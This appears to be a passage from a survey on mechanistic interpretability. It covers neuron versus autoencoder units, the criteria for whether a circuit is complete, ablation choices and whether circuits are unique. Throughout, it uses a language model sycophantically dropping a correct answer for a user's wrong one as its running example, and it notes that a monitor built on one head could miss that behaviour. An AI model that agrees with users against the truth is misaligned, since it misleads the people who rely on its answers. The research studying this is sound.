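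Barez and colleagues caution that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal role in the model. The MIB benchmark has one track for comparing circuit discovery methods and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable. For multiple-choice science questions, Mueller and colleagues propose two variables, which are the position of the right option and its letter.

To tell them apart, they swap activations between two questions. Suppose the right option is fourth in a question with the letters A to D, and second in another with the letters W to Z. Transferring only the position from the second question to the first should make the model answer "B", while transferring only the letter should make it answer "X". The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

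| Units swapped | Gemma-2 2B, position | Gemma-2 2B, letter | Llama-3.1 8B, position | Llama-3.1 8B, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the variable | 76% (88%) | 88% (94%) | 74% (84%) | 88% (99%) |
| Selected entries of the residual stream | 63% (80%) | 82% (99%) | 69% (82%) | 85% (100%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54% (70%) | 70% (89%) | 55% (67%) | 74% (94%) |

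Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" to mean any entry of a hidden vector, in this case the residual stream rather than the inside of an MLP. The test also does not require the units to be understandable. A large set of entries could carry the position together even if no single entry had a clear meaning. The result gives reason to doubt that autoencoder features isolate variables well, but it isn't evidence that MLP neurons are easy to interpret. The track also leaves out questions the model gets wrong, so it does not test how a wrong opinion changes an answer.

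In October 2026, Cammarata defended MLP neurons more directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had mistaken ordinary generalisation for superposition. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had unrelated functions. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. The audits behind this estimate were preliminary, and the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single function.

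The essay divided researchers. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

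The model Tigges and colleagues tested may be unusually favourable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, whereas Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts. Although the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, it needed about twenty times as many per token. A circuit made of thousands of neurons may be hard to understand even if each neuron is easy to understand.

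Part of the dispute is about what counts as one job for a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the same output, "John", on two unrelated kinds of prompt: prompts where the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different prompts, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one job.

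Neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Using neurons instead of features would remove the need for a replacement model and its error nodes, but it would not explain where the heads attend. To find out how the user's opinion redirects the late head in the helium example, researchers would still have to study the head itself. Neurons or features could then help them identify the information in the head's query and keys that makes it attend to hydrogen.

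## When is a circuit complete?

Whatever its units, a circuit is a claim that certain parts of a model produce a behaviour and that the rest can be ignored. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for testing such a claim alongside their circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The circuit should reproduce the behaviour by itself (faithfulness), include every part that matters (completeness), and have no unnecessary parts (minimality).

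### The three criteria

Let M be the full model and C the circuit. To test the circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure the average logit difference that remains, F(C). F(M) is the same average for the intact model, and C∖K is the circuit after a further set of parts, K, has gone too. The criteria are then:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
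- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is a set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

An invented version of the helium example shows the reason for K. Suppose two early heads, A and B, each carry the user's opinion, and either is enough to make the model answer hydrogen (an OR gate). Here we want to explain the sycophantic answer, so we measure hydrogen's logit minus helium's, which is +2.5 with the opinion and −3.0 without it. We ablate a part by replacing its value with the one from the run without the opinion.

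A circuit that includes A but omits B is perfectly faithful, since it scores +2.5, the same as the model. If K contains only A, then removing K makes the circuit lose the opinion and fall to −3.0, while the model still has B and stays at +2.5. The incompleteness score is the difference, 5.5, which is as large as the opinion's whole effect.

Adding B makes the circuit complete, but removing either A or B alone then changes nothing, so a test that removes one head at a time would make both look unnecessary. The minimality criterion avoids this mistake because it measures the effect of removing A after the heads in K have already been removed. If K contains B, removing A lowers the score from +2.5 to −3.0.

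### How the indirect-object circuit scored

The circuit's logit difference fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, hence the figure of 87%. The circuit also passed the minimality test, although the threshold was low. For every head, the researchers found a set K that gave a minimality score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups such as the name movers, and sets built one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as high as possible. The random sets and whole groups gave small scores. The third method found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire logit difference, so the field's best-known circuit fails the hardest version of the completeness test. These sets mostly mixed heads from different groups, and the researchers did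 not explain why they mattered.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, making it more faithful than the full circuit. But removing whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. Without the three name movers, the model's logit difference drops by only 5% because the backups take over, but the simpler circuit has no backups. Under the third search, both circuits did about equally badly.

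### Completeness as removal

Nobody can test every K, so some later studies use a simpler definition that takes only one measurement to check. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. In the example with two opinion heads, the model still answers hydrogen when only A is removed, so a circuit that includes A but not B is incomplete by this definition.

The original definition allows K to be empty, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. The removal definition doesn't require faithfulness, and a single vital part may satisfy it. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP is the only MLP whose removal alone badly harms the Mary-and-John task. That MLP might well pass as a one-part circuit, although it explains almost nothing about how the model chooses "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, and removing the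 circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases. But repeated searches on the same model and task kept different edges, so passing the removal test doesn't show that a circuit contains every edge that matters.

In their study of logic gates, Chen and colleagues use the removal definition and prove which edges the smallest possible circuit needs:

| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit | Smallest complete circuit |
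|---|---|---|
| AND | All edges | Any one edge |
| OR | Any one edge | All edges |
| ADDER | All edges | All edges |

The two columns differ because removing one input breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate. Even a perfect search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard backups.

Edge attribution patching with noising misses every input to an OR gate, so the circuit it finds is unfaithful as well as incomplete. ACDC and learned masks usually keep part of the gate.

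Chen and colleagues tell the gates apart by searching once with noising and once with denoising. Keeping the edges that either search finds also fixes this problem. Running both searches roughly doubles the computation, but testing combinations of edges would take far more. Among the gates they found, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that the model needed together. Their analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, but in a real model one gate usually feeds another.

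### Ratios and scores above 1

The 87% figure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues also subtract the score of the empty circuit, ∅, in which every part is ablated:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network and m is the logit difference. The ratio has the same form as the normalised score for patching. In the example with two opinion heads, m(N) is +2.5 and m(∅) is −3.0, so a circuit that scores +3.6 has f = 6.6 / 5.5 = 1.2. The ratio probably exceeds 1 because the circuit omits parts that work against the answer, as with the high CPR scores in the BlackboxNLP competition.

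MIB's two summary scores treat such a circuit differently. Let k be the proportion of edges kept. Then

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In practice, the benchmark estimates them from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. CPR suits a search for parts that promote a behaviour, and it rewards overshooting. CMD suits a search for the whole mechanism, including the parts that oppose the answer. It also catches errors that cancel out. If f is 1.5 at half the sizes and 0.5 at the other half, CPR is a perfect-looking 1, while CMD is 0.5.

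The ratio is erratic on single questions. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) shows this with multiple-choice marketing questions, where the score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04 normally and −0.16 on the corrupted version. The gap between these scores was so small that a circuit scoring 0.10 had a ratio of 2.15. On another question, a circuit had a ratio of −1.57.

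They propose a score that always lies between 0 and 1:

NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

Both of those circuits score 0. Giving them the same score makes averages over many questions more stable, but the measure no longer distinguishes a poor circuit from a much worse one. With this measure and a search that also used paraphrases of each question, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered about 60% of its performance on an average exam question.

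### A circuit of 189 heads

The in-context learning circuit of Gao and Gao illustrates these criteria in a larger model. Besides the readers and copiers described earlier, it includes "writer" heads, which store the class of each example sentence at its label, and heads that detect repeated labels, which help activate the lookup. It also has 24 "brake" heads that push against the most recent label in the prompt. Removing the brake heads from the full model raised the logit difference by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

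At the last position, the faithfulness test kept the named heads and the late MLPs and replaced every other head's output with its value on a similar prompt. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model looks up a label but not how it stores the examples. The table gives the resulting logit differences for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads.

| Heads kept at the last position | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Labels such as "zorp" and "quil" |
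|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set the size of the 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the logit difference, but the table gives 49% and 59%. Replacing the other heads with averages instead gives 60% and 77%. Much of the rest came from hundreds of early heads with tiny individual effects, and adding the four with the largest effects barely increased the share kept.

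The other 110 heads came from a search that used ordinary words as labels, such as "animal" and "food". With these heads included, the circuit's logit difference was more than twice the intact model's, and MIB's ratio would be about 2.3 for both kinds of label. Most of the unnamed heads in the later layers also suppress the answer, so leaving them out strengthens it.

Gao and Gao call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there does no harm. But it would fail the original completeness test, because even with K empty, the circuit's logit difference is 0.89 away from the model's in one case and 1.26 in the other. Both gaps are larger than the model's own logit difference.

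The circuit may also not be minimal. Removing any single head lowered the logit difference by at most 0.14, and the researchers did not test each head with others already removed. They argue that the model needs many heads because each one is weak. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the logit difference, so an answer with a difference of 1.3 needs at least seven. When they removed seventeen of twenty readers and amplified the other three, they recovered at most about half of the loss, so weakness is only part of the explanation, and the seventeen must also carry information that the three lack.

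This circuit includes 189 heads, or 16% of those in Qwen3-4B, which is a slightly smaller share than the 18% of GPT-2 Small's heads in the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. But nobody can explain 189 heads one by one. The circuit can still be described briefly, as a few groups of heads that each do one job. Even a correct description of this kind can be of little help in repairing the model, because there may be no small set of heads to switch off.

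It also makes searches that test one head at a time less reliable. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head in the upper layers changed the logit difference by at most 0.12, but removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90. If many heads each carry a little information about the user's opinion, testing them one at a time could miss most of them.

### The score depends on the test

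Gao and Gao also found that the choice of replacement values could reverse a result. They first took these values from the next prompt in their dataset, which turned out to contain the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The 79-head circuit then seemed to outperform the intact model by 0.49 on labels like "foo" and "bar". With properly matched prompts, it did worse than the intact model by 0.28. When they used averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads.

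Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind any such test:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

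One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about ablation. It then retested the Mary-and-John circuit. The original score of 87% came from replacing whole nodes with averages at the positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating edges instead pushed the typical score well above 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from another prompt instead of averages, and when ablation covered every position instead of only the specified ones. Some results fell below 0%.

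Even with one fixed method, the circuit matched the model only on average. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Because of these outliers, it matters whether the averaging is done before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%.

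The choice of ablation partly defines the task, so better measurement cannot settle every disagreement. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the tiny transformer that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter. Substituting values from another prompt preserves that information, so the circuit can omit the edge, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. Similarly, zero ablation tests whether the Mary-and-John circuit includes the parts that make the model output a name at all, while averages over similar sentences leave that behavior in place.

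If a circuit consists of edges, the test should keep only those edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any node that the circuit uses. A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges by the earlier count, so if the circuit uses only one of them, this looser test also keeps the other 408.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested the edges that ACDC selected under all five test conditions in five Pythia models. These edges form a shared core smaller than any full circuit. Keeping only these edges gave an accuracy of 12–62%, while keeping every outgoing edge of the same nodes gave 51–99%. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

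The looser test doesn't always give the higher score. For the Mary-and-John circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores by ablating edges than by ablating nodes. A likely reason is that the extra edges kept by node ablation include some that reduce the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues also measured the logit difference, which can be higher for a circuit than for the full model, whereas the Pythia study measured accuracy.

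### What a proof can guarantee

All these tests use a finite set of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit stays faithful across a continuous region of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give both the same input. A verifier program then checks whether any input in the region could make their outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They also prove that the circuit stays faithful when the ablated parts are set to any values that some input in the region could produce.

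They also define four grades of minimality for a faithful circuit:

- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one particular part breaks it.
- Locally minimal: removing any single part breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of parts breaks it.
- Cardinally minimal: no smaller faithful circuit exists.

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary parts if those parts cancel out. Suppose part 1 computes the right answer, while parts 2 and 3 each flip it under the same condition. Removing only one of the two flips makes the answer wrong whenever that condition holds. But both can be removed together, because part 1 is correct by itself.

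Stronger guarantees require more computation. If n is the number of parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of checks that grows with log n, while finding a locally minimal one can take a number that grows with n². For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, ignoring constant factors, that means about 15 checks for a quasi-minimal circuit and up to about a billion for a locally minimal one. Each check is also a demanding calculation. Hadad and colleagues tested only image models, where tiny changes to the input could break the circuits that ordinary sampling had found.

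Applied to language, these guarantees would cover a small region around a prompt's token vectors. That region contains mostly vectors that match no word, and it probably excludes the paraphrases researchers care about. The guarantees also don't include completeness. For an OR gate, the smallest faithful circuit keeps only one branch, so proving that a circuit is cardinally minimal would also prove that it omits the backups.

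### A checklist for a claimed circuit

1. Is the claim about a set of heads or about particular edges, and at which token positions? The test should ablate everything else at that same level of detail.
2. Did the researchers measure faithfulness on prompts that they had not used to find the circuit?
3. Do they report the scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit, as well as the ratio? A ratio well above 1 suggests that opposing parts are missing.
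4. How much does the score vary between prompts?
5. Does the circuit clearly beat random sets of the same size from the same layers?
6. Does the result survive a second reasonable choice of replacement values?
7. When the researchers remove groups of parts from both the circuit and the model, do the two still agree? They should search for the worst groups as well as trying random ones.
8. Does removing the circuit from the model destroy the behaviour, and does the model still perform well on other tasks?
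9. Does each part matter, at least once its possible backups are gone?
10. For sycophantic agreement, does the circuit alone answer hydrogen when the user suggests it and helium when the user gives no opinion? A circuit that always favours hydrogen would pass a test that used only the first kind of prompt.

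## Does a behaviour have only one circuit?

Two very different circuits can do equally well on tests like these. Statisticians face a similar problem when data depend only on the sum a + b. No amount of data can then distinguish a = 1, b = 4 from a = 2, b = 3, so a and b are not identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to circuits. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

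### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no errors.

The 85 circuits also had about 536 valid readings each, on average. A valid reading assigns a logic gate to every neuron in the circuit, and the gates have to fit together. A neuron's gate can depend on which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 1.5 count.

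The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For example, a network could compute XOR as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to neurons. In every case, swapping the neurons' values between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted.

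The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they use the same parts for many tasks. But no network had exactly one reading. The counts are inflated because they include circuits with unnecessary parts, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations still didn't narrow them to one.

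### Rival circuits in a language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have already found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each produced the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. After twenty such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

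They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If many edges each add a little to the logit difference, any set of edges whose contributions add up to a large enough total can be a circuit. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 edges out of 40, so many different sets will have almost the same total. The argument assumes that contributions roughly add up and that the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin.

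But choosing the right name is a lenient test. The same researchers found that a circuit of just three edges chose the right name 86.7% of the time. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of a name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers the logit of "John" more. This shortcut skips most of the steps that Wang and colleagues traced in the intact model.

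Fewer alternative circuits pass a stricter test. The researchers also ran Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method, from different random starting points. When circuits only had to favour the right answer, the two least similar shared 6.4% of their edges. This minimum overlap rose to 34% when circuits had to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

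Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June, Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether models copy rare and common words in different ways. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per condition with fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

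In every model, two circuits shared slightly more edges if they came from the same band, which at first suggested that the circuits specialise. In the largest model, circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%.

The researchers then tested whether these structural differences mattered. They took the edges that appeared under all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. The added edges helped 81–97% as much on other bands as on the band where they were found, so they were not specialised for that band.

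The edges common to all five conditions kept only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in the four models above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore had a common core, but keeping only the edges found in all five conditions would have missed much of it.

These results could also mean that the tests can't detect different mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or using a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate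 mechanisms, at least when these are as distinct as copying and memory.

In August, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about the same model. This matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the Mary-and-John task throughout and varied seven choices in the analysis, such as the method for scoring edges, the replacement values and the metric. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

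A fixed rule summarised each circuit in a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

The circuits also seemed to behave differently. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

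But the circuits did contain some information. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs gave different statements, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. The comparison has to hold size fixed because large random sets touch every part of the model and so always produce the same statement.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a repeated sequence | Choosing between "Mary" and "John" |
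| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | Mainly the analyst's settings |
| Search method | ACDC | Edge attribution patching and its variants |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Edges shared by two circuits | 37–79% on average | 4% (median) |
| Main test of function | Whether edges found for one band help on another | Whether circuits are right on the same prompts |

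### What could reconcile the two studies

Much of the gap in overlap comes from circuit size. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 10,000, they can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges, even if the larger contains all of the smaller one. By Mahale's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs can share at most 4%. A median of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the circuits rely on different parts.

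Many of Mahale's circuits also barely worked. A third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two circuits that perform at chance will rarely be right on the same prompts, but this doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. In the other study, nearly all the circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

Mahale's largest circuits were about 95% accurate, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. This is better evidence that the circuits differ, although at that accuracy it depends on a small number of errors.

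The same concern about chance applies to Bayat Makou and colleagues. Above 70 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 92% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on

0.92² + 0.08² = 85%

of examples. Their case for a single mechanism therefore rests on the transfer tests and on swapping internal values between bands. Mahale did neither, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other about function.

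Changing the settings can also change the question, as Miller and colleagues showed for replacement values. Two analysts who choose different values may both be right because they are answering different questions. But if an analyst reports only that "the behaviour depends on early layers", the reader can't tell which question was answered.

Two searches may return different circuits even with the same settings, because the search is noisy, because more than one set of edges passes the same test, or because the model has several independent routes to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct support for the first two explanations. Their results are also compatible with independent routes, but testing for these would require removing several circuits separately and together.

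### Circuits across versions of a task

The choice of task may also explain part of the disagreement. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested whether it worked on another version about as well as that version's own circuit did. The table counts the results for 136 pairs of versions, across three models.

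| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time, which fits the common core that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a similar task. Circuits for the Mary-and-John task, which Mahale used, usually didn't transfer in both directions. Only some behaviours may have one stable circuit, so a result for copying may not carry over to sycophantic agreement.

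When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one version's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may only partly overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 for faithfulness on that version but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The seven pairs whose circuits transferred in neither direction are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, but they make up only 5% of the total.

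High faithfulness doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms either. Rai and colleagues combined addition and the box task in one dataset and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits and 70% appeared in just one. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores might think it was a single mechanism. Pooling several types of sycophancy in one dataset could hide separate mechanisms in the same way.

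Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They calculate edge scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and then find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and test them by comparing how well each circuit works on the other clusters.

Splitting a dataset has its own risk, because it can create a shortcut for the circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, removing the three edges described above from circuits already found lowered average accuracy on the full Mary-and-John dataset to 52.3%. When the researchers banned those edges from new searches, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. After splitting the prompts by which name came first, they found circuits that worked even with the ban. They take this as evidence that the three edges are not essential. But within each half, the right name is always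 in the same place, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the first or second name without detecting which one is repeated.

### Are sets of neurons unique?

The same question arises for circuits made of neurons. In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay in defence of neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" after 18 neurons are removed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing different ones would have the same effect.

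Yavuz used three smaller models and questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. On 28 of 32 questions, this changed the model's preferred answer to that of the simpler question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never caused this change.

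Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such rivals were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are tentative. Arithmetic could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons moves the logit difference by 0.5. If "Scar" leads by 2, any five neurons will change the answer, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If it leads by 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

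For sycophantic agreement, the set of neurons that seems responsible could therefore depend on how confident the model was in its original answer. A study that measured only whether the answer flipped might find many alternative sets on questions where the model was unsure.

In Yavuz's tests, the groups had similar effects when the question was reworded but much weaker effects on other questions. In an experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing those 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their values were nearly constant across the questions, so the neurons seem to support answering in general rather than carry information about a particular city. In a study of sycophancy, a comparison with random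 neurons could similarly make neurons that help with any multiple-choice question look as if they carried the user's opinion.

### Certifying a stable circuit

If small changes to the prompts change the circuit, one remedy is to keep only the parts that survive such changes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guarantee. The method deletes each prompt from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge is "in" if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold τ, and "out" if the share that reject it is reliably above τ. Otherwise the method abstains and also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

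With 99.9% confidence, an edge's status as "in" or "out" will then stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. With p = 0.99, the guarantee covers 59 changes, but each search then uses only about 1% of the prompts, so the dataset has to be large.

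On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges (still about 4,200), while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On the greater-than task, the certified circuit needed 1% and EAP-IG needed 4%. Many of the edges that EAP-IG selects therefore seem to depend on the particular prompts.

The guarantee covers the stability of the search, whereas Hadad and colleagues certify how one fixed circuit behaves across a range of inputs. Neither guarantee shows that the circuit is unique. In the helium example, suppose two heads each carry the user's opinion, and the search selects one in half the runs and the other in the rest. Neither head reaches the threshold, so the certified circuit would omit both. A different metric or replacement value could produce a different, equally stable circuit.

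A lower threshold might keep such heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each prompt and keeps the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This loses the formal guarantee, but in their study, edges that appeared in most conditions preserved the behaviour much better than edges that appeared in all conditions.

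### What a single circuit supports

A single faithful circuit is evidence that certain parts of a model can produce a behaviour on the tested prompts when the rest of the model is set to particular replacement values. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful for prediction or control. If changing a circuit reliably stops a model from abandoning correct answers, even on new questions, and causes no other harm, it may not matter that another circuit would also have worked.

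But the circuit alone doesn't show that the model depends on those parts. If a search finds one head that carries the user's opinion, a monitor built on that head could miss answers where another head carries it. The model might also still answer hydrogen after the head is removed. Researchers would have to test the circuit separately for monitoring and for removal before relying on it for either.

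Two research groups may report different heads for sycophantic agreement even if the model has only one mechanism for it, because they used different settings or because their searches picked different parts of that mechanism. Researchers could learn more by running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts, with the same metric and replacement values, and then removing the two circuits separately and together.

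## Which parts of a model carry a user's wrong opinion into the answer?

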